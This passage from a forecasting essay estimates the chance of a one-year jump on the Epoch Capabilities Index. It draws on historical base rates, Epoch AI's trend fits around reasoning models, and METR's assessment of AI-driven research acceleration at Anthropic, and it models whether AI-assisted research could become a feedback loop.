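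That rate is too low for the question about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which concerns a jump of one year rather than a hundred. When AI Impacts lowered its threshold from a hundred years to ten, the number of robust jumps rose from 14 to 20, a factor of about 1.4. If another tenfold reduction had the same effect, robust jumps of at least one year would be twice as common as those of at least a century, which gives a probability of about 0.4% over two years. If we include the jumps that were not robust, the same reasoning gives about 3%.

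Calendar years may be the wrong unit for such a fast-moving field. In a technology that doubles every two years, a ten-year jump is a 32-fold gain and a century's jump is about a quadrillion-fold, so it could hardly ever produce one. Counting new records instead of years avoids this problem. About 1.4% of AI Impacts' new data points were robust jumps of over a century. Comparing that with 0.1% a year suggests that new data points came very roughly 14 years apart, so a century was worth about seven of them. If the best index score rises five times a year, a one-year jump is worth about five records, which is a similar departure. The chance of at least one in ten new records over two years is then

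1 − (1 − 0.014)^10 ≈ 13%

The records for chess, Go and ImageNet give a rough check. Together they cover about 66 years and include three reported jumps of more than a year's progress, if AlphaGo counts. That implies a 4.5% chance of a jump per year, or 9% over two years. Using famous cases inflates this estimate, though historians of the field may have overlooked smaller jumps that would raise it.

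A forecaster could defend a starting point anywhere from about 0.4% to 13%. The low end comes from treating a year of AI progress like a year in shipbuilding and counting only clear departures from the trend, which suits an index that rises steadily. The high end accounts for how much faster AI sets new records. Counting by records suits AI better, but the trends counted were chosen because they had jumps, and an index that averages many tests should jump less often than a single feature of a product. Around 5% is a reasonable compromise before considering AI's own recent history.

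## Checking AI's own record for jumps

The starting estimate of about 5% came from bridges, aircraft, game-playing programs and other older technologies. The record for language models is much shorter but more relevant. In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study of whether AI progress had recently sped up. One of its curves allows for a sudden step, so the study also provides evidence about jumps.

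### Eight curves and four measures

The researchers used four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index, and results from WeirdML V2. They built the mathematics index from several sets of competition and research-level problems. WeirdML V2 is a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

For the mathematics index, they assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

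1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Estimating all the abilities and difficulties together puts models that took different questions on one scale, as long as the sets of questions overlap.

They then fitted eight curves to each measure:

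| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and their own rate |
| Bent line | The rate may change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of the time elapsed |
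| Exponential | The rate grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | The rate becomes infinite on some future date |

Of these, only the two separate lines can contain a jump.

A curve with more adjustable parts nearly always fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured its errors on the models that followed. They then repeated the test, adding one model at a time to the fitted data. They ranked the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. They also checked whether the ranking changed when they left out single models or short stretches of time.

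### A step on three measures, none on the fourth

Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started above the line for other models and was roughly two to three times as steep, which makes the change both a level shift and a slope change.

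The evidence for a step is weaker than the evidence for acceleration. On each measure taken alone, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. The separate lines benefited from hindsight, because the researchers divided the models into two groups in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered, and nobody could have made that division in June 2024. The three measures aren't independent either, since mathematics tests also feed into the ECI.

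On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch's researchers suggest the benchmark's restrictions may explain this. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work of that kind. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

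The researchers also warn against generalising from the other three measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. In that case, late 2024 brought a jump in checkable work but a smaller change in capability as a whole.

### How large the step was

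In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI gives the values of the two ECI lines by date. The line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6.4 points a year, which Epoch rounds to 6, and the line for reasoning models rises by about 14. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the lines stood at 132.6 and 137.3. That step of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

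The rule proposed earlier for the ECI gives a more generous result. At 6.4 points a year, a one-year jump requires a rise of 8 points within three months. Before 12 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0. o1-mini raised it to 136.6, which fell short, but the full o1 then raised it to 142.7, a total rise of 12.7 points that meets the threshold.

Epoch dates o1 to 17 December, five days too late for a three-month period starting on 12 September. But OpenAI had already given o1 to ChatGPT users on 5 December, and using that date puts the rise of 12.7 points inside the period. The rise would still count as a jump if the old rate had been 8.3 points a year, the figure in another of Epoch's analyses, because the threshold would then be 10.4.

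The record contains one event that qualifies as a one-year jump under a reasonable choice of dates, though two releases produced it. Its 12.7-point gain would fall well short of today's threshold of 17.5 points.

### Several lines arriving together

Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, the companies building reasoning models increased their use of reinforcement learning, let models use more inference compute, and had them write out their reasoning. The step in late 2024 may therefore be a case of several lines of research succeeding at once, which Herd's argument depends on.

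They were hardly independent, though, because reinforcement learning produced the long written reasoning that used the extra inference compute. People who expect smooth progress can fairly describe them as one advance with three visible effects.

The scores in Epoch AI's table allow a partial check, because some companies released closely related models with and without long written reasoning:

| Without long reasoning | ECI | With long reasoning | ECI | Difference |
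|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |

DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, a gain equal to a year of progress at the old rate. Both were built on the same base model, so better pretraining cannot explain the gain. The difference between the two Gemini models is much smaller, and it is less than the uncertainty in either score.

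Comparing these pairs measures the effect of the whole package, but not of each part. DeepSeek's next version of V3, from March 2025, scored 137.1 without writing long chains of reasoning, which closed 4 points of the 6.6-point gap. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the training rather than from the extra text written when answering. But DeepSeek could also have improved V3 in other ways during those three months.

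A proper test would start from one base model and vary the three things separately:

- **Training.** Compare the model before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems.
- **Inference compute.** Give both versions a small and then a large computing budget for each question. The untrained version can spend the large budget on many attempts and a majority vote.
- **Written reasoning.** Use a looped network, which can do the same amount of extra computation without writing anything, and compare it with a model that writes its steps.

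If reinforcement learning raises the score as much with the small budget as with the large one, most of the credit belongs to the training. If the large budget helps the untrained version just as much, most of the credit belongs to inference compute. The most interesting result for the question of sudden jumps would be large gains only when both are present, because the credit could not then be divided between them. Early attempts at reinforcement learning on reasoning failed because models could not yet sustain long chains of reasoning, so some dependence of this kind is likely.

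### Did progress speed up before reasoning models?

Another analysis by Epoch AI places the change too early for reasoning models to have caused it. The researchers took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and picked out the 17 that had set records. They fitted two connected straight lines to those 17, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend where the lines met. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. Progress ran at 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it.

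The evidence for the bend is fairly good. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the bent line beat a single straight line about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The date of the bend is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, but even the end of that interval comes before the first reasoning model.

Part of the puzzle is a matter of geometry. Two lines that have to meet cannot show a jump, so if a jump did happen, the best fit will turn it into an earlier bend. The lines in the September 2026 update show how much earlier. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the other, and it is steeper by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines cross 0.6 years earlier:

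4.7 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 0.6

That is early February 2024. A jump in September followed by faster progress could therefore produce a bend in the spring of 2024, or even earlier, although nothing changed at that time.

Non-reasoning models on their own also show a bend, so geometry isn't the whole explanation. Their best score rose 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then 11.1 points by February 2025, to 137.6. The straight line that Epoch AI fitted to these models passes below the first and last of them and above those in the middle, as a straight line does when the data curve upwards.

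There are several possible causes:

- Companies may have used reinforcement learning on checkable problems before they had models write long chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming for its time, which fits this explanation, but Anthropic has not published enough about its training to confirm it.
- Companies may have improved their training data, by selecting it more carefully or by having models write some of it. From late 2024 on, they could also train ordinary models on the output of reasoning models.
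- GPT-4 may have been exceptionally early. If it was well ahead of its time in March 2023, other companies needed a year to catch up, and the rapid gains of 2024 were partly a return to normal progress.

If the last explanation is right, the slow year of 2023 is also a poor basis for the old trend. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so progress during 2023 may have been faster than it looks.

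The answer affects the size of the jump. If the old rate had already reached 11 points a year when o1-mini came out, the gap between the lines would equal about five months of progress instead of nine. A one-year jump would need a rise of nearly 14 points in three months, so the 12.7-point rise up to o1 would no longer qualify. The new slope would be about a quarter steeper than the old one, instead of more than twice as steep. This is the lowest reasonable estimate of the effect of reasoning models, because it measures the old rate from February 2024, after a year in which the record had barely moved.

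Most likely, progress sped up somewhat during 2024 and reasoning models then added a jump. It is still unclear how much of the lasting acceleration is due to these models.

### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI also fitted a bent line to METR's measure, and found that progress became 40% faster in October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released. Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, but on the ECI the speedup came before reasoning models appeared rather than after.

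METR's time horizon estimates show no jump when reasoning models arrived. On an earlier version of its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not write long chains of reasoning, reached 30 minutes in October, and o1 reached 39 in December. The margins of error are wide, so the order of the models is uncertain, but a large jump in September should have been easier to see than these small differences.

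Globaia, an organisation that publishes charts of global trends, puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon since 2023 at 129 days. The ECI implies almost the same figure. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At the ECI's pace of 14 points a year, the horizon should double 2.8 times a year, or every 130 days. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch worked out the conversion from many of the same models.

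If the horizon doubles every 129 days, a one-year jump would put a model at about seven times the trend. Even a jump that large could be hard to confirm. METR's November 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours on the earlier tests, but its confidence interval ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. That range covers 3.5 doublings, or more than a year of progress.

The tests are also too easy for newer models. According to Globaia, the best model could complete tasks of about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The time horizon therefore cannot show whether a jump happened in the second half of 2026.

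### The record up to November 2026

From September 2024 to June 2026, the ECI frontier rose at a nearly constant rate. Thirteen reasoning models set records, and all of them scored within 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress, of Epoch AI's trend line. GPT-5, whose score Epoch sets at 150 to fix the scale, came out when the line stood at 150.1. GPT-6 Astra, which improved so much on ARC-AGI-3, scored 167 on the ECI in September 2026. The line extended to its launch date stands at 165.3, so Astra was only about six weeks ahead. Scores rose far more on a benchmark of one unusual skill than on an average over many skills, as we would expect from AI Impacts' findings about narrow and broad measures.

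Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Globaia's chart, which uses Epoch's data, gives it a score of 174. On Epoch's own site, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on the index. It doesn't confirm the exact figure of 174, so the following calculation is provisional.

On 12 November 2026, the extended line stands at 168.0. The excess in years is

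(174 − 168.0) ÷ 14.2 ≈ 0.42

which is about five months of progress. That is well short of one year, but nearly three times the largest departure among the thirteen earlier records. Epoch's 90% interval for a new record on that date runs from 164.5 to 174.1, so 174 is just inside it. The interval applies to a single record, and companies have set several since June. If four records were independent, the chance that at least one would land in the top 5% of its range would be about 19%.

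Fable 5.2 also falls short on the three-month rule. The best score was 162.5 in early August, so it rose by about 11.5 points in the three months to Fable 5.2's release. A one-year jump requires a rise of 17.5 points.

Three kinds of error affect the result:

- **Measurement.** Epoch's intervals for the best recent models extend about 3 points either way. If the interval for Fable 5.2 is similar, its lead is between two and a half and eight months.
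- **Re-estimation.** Between an edition with data to December 2025 and the edition of September 2026, the scores of leading models from late 2025 moved by up to 1.3 points, or about a month of progress.
- **Mixed editions.** The trend line comes from the September edition, and the 174 from a later one. Globaia's chart gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in March 2023, while the September table gives 126.2. A revised estimate could explain the difference, or Globaia may have used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9 in September.

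The last of these could remove most of the excess. Epoch fixes the scale at two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but a new fit can stretch the scale beyond those points. If the later edition stretched everything above 150 by a fifth, the trend would be at 171.6 in mid-November and rise by 17 points a year. Fable 5.2 would then be less than two months ahead of the trend. This stretch is hypothetical, but ruling it out would require refitting the trend line to the later edition.

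Heavy use of inference compute may account for some of the gain. Fable 5.2 came first on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65, but it produced almost four times as much text as the median model and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). The ECI frontier counts the best score at any price, so it includes gains of this kind. Such a gain is more likely to be a level shift, though, because a company cannot keep multiplying the time and cost of each answer for long.

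There is also reason to suspect that progress has sped up. METR's study of Anthropic put recent progress there at about 1.9 times its earlier pace, and thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 is closely related to the models in that study.

The index may overstate how much more useful the new models are. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

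### Sorting the events

We can learn little from the ECI about the period before GPT-4. In the data that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, 8.7 points above the record set in January. At the rate of progress over the next two years, a gain of that size would have taken a year. But the uncertainty interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, and three months of earlier scores are not enough to establish a trend.

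| Event | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | Cannot be classified | No reliable earlier trend |
| Faster progress among non-reasoning models, 2024 | Probably a slope change | 11.1 points in a year after a flat year, though GPT-4 may have been unusually early |
| o1-mini and o1, September to December 2024 | Level shift, followed by a steeper slope | Five to nine months of progress between the two trend lines, and possibly more than a year by the three-month rule |
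| METR's time horizon, 2024 | Slope change | Growth sped up by 40%, with no visible step |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Neither | On the trend line |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Neither on the ECI | Six weeks ahead of the line, despite a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Cannot yet be classified | About five months ahead, on a single reading and mixed editions |

The next few records should settle the last case. If Fable 5.2 was a level shift, new records will stay about 6 points above the old trend line. If the rate has doubled, the gap will grow by 3.5 points every three months and reach about 13 by May 2027. Earlier records have stayed within 2.2 points of their trend, so six months should be enough to distinguish a level shift from a doubled rate, if all the scores come from the same edition of the index.

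## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

If AI progress has sped up with Fable 5.2, AI itself may be part of the cause. Researchers at AI companies use models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better model can help them build the next one sooner.

This differs from the compounding that Herd described, in which better memory and better reasoning together produce more than the sum of their separate gains. That gain happens once, and the next advance takes as much human work as before. When a better model speeds up research, all later advances come sooner, including those unrelated to memory or reasoning. In Weitzman's model, Herd's compounding is one successful combination, while faster research raises the number of combinations that researchers can test.

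The recent trend already includes whatever help researchers got from AI. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds extra progress for AI assistance may count the same progress twice. The addition makes sense only if the assistance keeps growing.

### What agents can speed up

A company can have hundreds of AI agents work on different ideas at the same time. Agents also shorten each test because they write code and read results quickly. They can also try combinations of known methods that no person has time to test.

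Training runs still take time. Suppose a 20-week project consists of eleven weeks of programming, analysis and discussion and nine weeks of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the programming, analysis and discussion six times as fast, the project takes 10.8 weeks. Making them twelve times as fast saves less than one further week. Even infinitely fast agents could not finish in under nine weeks. The company could run more projects side by side, but they would all need chips, and so would the agents.

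Judgement about what to try may be scarce too. If agents propose a thousand experiments and the company has enough chips to run fifty, choosing badly wastes much of the gain. The agents that worked on the nanoGPT speedrun also needed people's ideas.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

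Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called AECI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

METR also used the interviews and other internal data to reach its overall judgement that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown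 calls*.

The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

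In thezvi's view, the public models alone don't rule out a single large step as the explanation for the faster pace, but the unreleased models do, because they kept improving at that pace. A single large step would make a line fitted to the whole year steeper even if the rate before and after it were the same. The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, was clearly large. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the rise in ECI between them into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87, though the 87 hours was not measured directly.

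The figure of 1.9 depends on other choices in the analysis, and Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across them. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's scores may have understated its earlier progress, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real rate.

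The study may be consistent with the nearly constant rise in the best public ECI score up to June 2026, because that record covers every company and leaves out unreleased models. A company behind the frontier can double its own rate of progress without changing the frontier's pace until it takes the lead, after which the frontier moves at the company's rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, partly because Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and made up an increasing share of the total.

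### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without AI would be 1.2 units a year. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If progress has actually sped up by a factor of only 1.4, the same 80% share means that AI makes research about 1.3 times as fast.

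METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, which grew no faster than before. But other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic uses the index, records that the company had earlier credited the upward bend in its scores to advances by human researchers. Although the index can show that progress sped up, it can't identify the cause.

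Staff report much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. Their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier was about half that. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

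Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When AI makes code easier to write, people write programs that were not worth writing before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for such claims. Under this test, a fourfold gain means the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The article considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models passed this test in April.

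The polls and the benchmark figure could both be true. In the 20-week project, speeding up eleven weeks of work twelvefold makes the whole project only about twice as fast, because the other nine weeks take as long as before. The split between eleven and nine weeks is invented, so the example doesn't confirm either number.

### The redactions and the replies

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of it was ambiguous even to those who saw it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

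Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make the study harder to check, but said the details would help other developers go faster too. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safety measures to what its models can do.

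Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, criticised Anthropic's earlier disclosure in its public Risk Report for August, which put the effect of AI on the company's research at less than a doubling. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just under two, and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

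Anthropic's August statement and METR's main estimate don't strictly contradict each other. Anthropic's statement compares research with and without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reported at the time, while METR's estimate compares progress now with progress before October 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, research is still less than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Brinsa's complaint about disclosure still holds, because readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

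In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold in the company's own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the acceleration study, concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

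The size of the speed-up surprised several specialists. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR did not set out to confirm its own forecast, which is some reason to trust the result. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark estimate against public scores, but they have almost no way to check the 80% share, which is best treated as an informed guess.

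### Returns to research effort

The rate might double only once, or the first doubling might lead to more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought analysed the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on AI software and hardware stays fixed. The outcome then depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

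Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones. If software efficiency doubles, so does the AI workforce. But easy discoveries come first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more effort than the last. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the effort required, which happens when *r* is above one.

If *r* = 2, doubling the total effort doubles software twice, so a single doubling of software requires the total to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The next doubling takes 1.41 times as much new effort as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long.

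With *r* = 0.5, doubling the total effort raises software only by a factor of 1.41, and doubling software requires four times the total effort. Each doubling then takes four times as much new effort as the one before, so twice as many researchers need twice as long to complete it.

| Doubling of software | Time it takes if *r* = 2 | Time it takes if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
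| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

In the first case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so physical limits would have to end the process. In the second, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Progress accelerates much less when *r* is just above one. With *r* = 1.2, the pace of progress doubles only after six doublings of software, which take about four and a half years if the first doubling takes a year.

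Eth and Davidson judged from past software improvements that a value above one is plausible, but the evidence is consistent with a wide range of values. Their model also assumes full automation, which Anthropic has not yet reached. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

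### Computation and other limits

Tom Cunningham and colleagues have also modelled whether AI's help with research could feed back strongly enough to sustain itself. One way to see what that requires is to add experiments to the returns model. Suppose that

effective effort = (AI researchers)^*a* × (computation for experiments)^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is between zero and one and measures how much researchers matter compared with computation. If *a* is 0.5 and computation stays fixed, twice as many AI researchers supply only 1.41 times the effective effort. In the example with *r* = 2, the next doubling of software needs exactly that much more, so every doubling takes 12 months and nothing accelerates. The condition for acceleration is now that *a* × *r* is above one, which is harder to meet than *r* above one.

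However, more efficient training methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. This weakens the limit, though less for ideas that researchers can test only at the scale of a frontier model.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, expects practical limits of this kind to stop AI assistance from turning into a runaway loop. Agents can automate only part of the work that goes into a frontier model. Each additional agent helps less, because agents repeat one another's work and someone has to sort through the results. Companies also have to divide scarce chips among competing teams, which is a problem of money and internal politics that a better coding agent doesn't solve.

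METR's study offers little direct information about *r*, because people still direct the research and do much of it. But METR saw no evidence that significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or computation for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, computation is less of a constraint for now than Lambert's account suggests. METR isn't confident in this finding, though. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

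Lambert would expect a gap like the one between the twelvefold gain for individuals and the doubling for the company. The November evidence therefore counts against the view that practical limits would keep AI's effect on research small, but it gives little reason to think that research will exceed a few times its old rate despite those limits.

### One rise in speed or a feedback loop

METR's figures fit both a slope change, with progress settling at about twice the old rate, and the early part of a feedback loop. Both remain possible even if AI caused most of the acceleration. AI could have produced a slope change by speeding up programming once, if waiting for experiments now takes up most of the remaining time.

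A single boost might even fade. In the returns model, software improves in proportion to the percentage growth of the total research effort so far. If AI suddenly doubles research productivity, that total grows faster at first, but as it gets larger, the same yearly effort adds a smaller percentage. AI's help has to keep increasing to hold progress at twice the old rate.

The table shows three possible paths from October 2026, all starting at 1.9 times the old rate. The fading path assumes that the boost is new and that research effort would otherwise grow by half each year. In the feedback loop, the rate of progress grows by half each year. Both growth figures are illustrative.

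| Time from October 2026 | Fading boost | Slope change | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 years of old progress | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

After six months, the paths differ by less than ten weeks of progress at the old rate. After a year, all three results would still fall inside METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It may therefore take about two years to tell the paths apart from benchmark scores alone, and AECI may stop being a useful measure before then because Anthropic's models already do so well on many of its tests.

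Measuring research directly could give an answer sooner. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams using its newest model and teams using last year's, and record how long each takes to reach the same gain in training efficiency. If every new model shortens the work by a larger proportion than the last, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If the newest model saves hardly any more time than its predecessor, something else has become the bottleneck. A shift from models assisting researchers to models contributing fully autonomously would also point to a stronger loop, especially if they contributed new ideas and not only more tests of old ones.

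Comparing Anthropic with other companies provides a further check. If AI is causing Anthropic's acceleration, developers with equally capable internal models should speed up by a similar amount. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be specific to Anthropic, such as a better training method or a slow start.

Even at three times the usual rate, the top of METR's range, the frontier would gain only 10.5 ECI points in three months, well short of the 17.5 needed for a one-year jump. But faster research would shorten the time a company has to withhold its models for their release to cause a jump. If the frontier inside the companies moved at 1.9 times the usual rate, it would gain almost 18 points in eight months. If the leading company withheld its new models for that long, and no rival released anything better, the public index would cross the threshold on the day the company released them.

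## Making a forecast and comparing it with published ones

Most published forecasts are about how fast AI will improve or when it will reach some milestone, and few give a probability for a sudden jump. These forecasts still help us estimate that probability, because we measure a jump against a trend, and several of them include predictions about whether the current trend will last.

### How long reasoning training could keep growing

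When reasoning models were new, companies had spent very little on the reinforcement learning that produced them. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1 million on this stage of R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions pretraining a single model. Companies could therefore raise these budgets by a few orders of magnitude, and Epoch expected much better results soon.

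In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* considered when the rapid growth in reasoning training compute would end. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much reasoning compute. Total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is part of that total, so it can't grow faster than the total for long.

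The time left depends on how far reasoning training was below the total. If *g* is that gap in powers of ten, growth of ten times every four months closes three powers a year, while the total moves away by about 0.6:

years until the two meet = *g* / (3 − 0.6)

If the computation used for reasoning training grows tenfold every five months, a hundredfold gap between it and the largest training runs closes in ten months, and a thousandfold gap in fifteen. Nobody outside the companies knew the size of the gap. R1's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations and the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶, but o1 and o3 may have used more than R1. Epoch AI concluded that the fast growth could end within about a year, and that progress in reasoning might slow afterwards.

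The article also gave reasons why the slowdown might come sooner or later than that. Companies could run out of suitable problems to train on, or the skills might not carry over from mathematics and code to other work. But if better data and algorithms had caused most of the improvement, progress could stay fast after the computation stopped growing so quickly.

Companies publish too little for anyone to check the prediction about computation, but the predicted slowdown in capability had not appeared eighteen months later. The best ECI score rose at a nearly constant rate until June 2026, and the provisional reading for November is above that trend. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training computation fits the explanation about data and algorithms. Epoch may still have been right about computation if other improvements made up for the shortfall.

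The argument also applies to any new method that starts out cheap. If learning in the weights began to work in a $1 million training run, a company could multiply the spending by a hundred in eight months at o3's pace. Capability might rise steeply for most of a year. On a public index, the rise would look like a jump only if the company released nothing during that time.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

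Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits the evidence about as well as continued exponential growth. Their model uses S-curves, which rise faster and faster up to an inflection point and then more and more slowly towards a ceiling. It splits METR's time horizon into two components:

time horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

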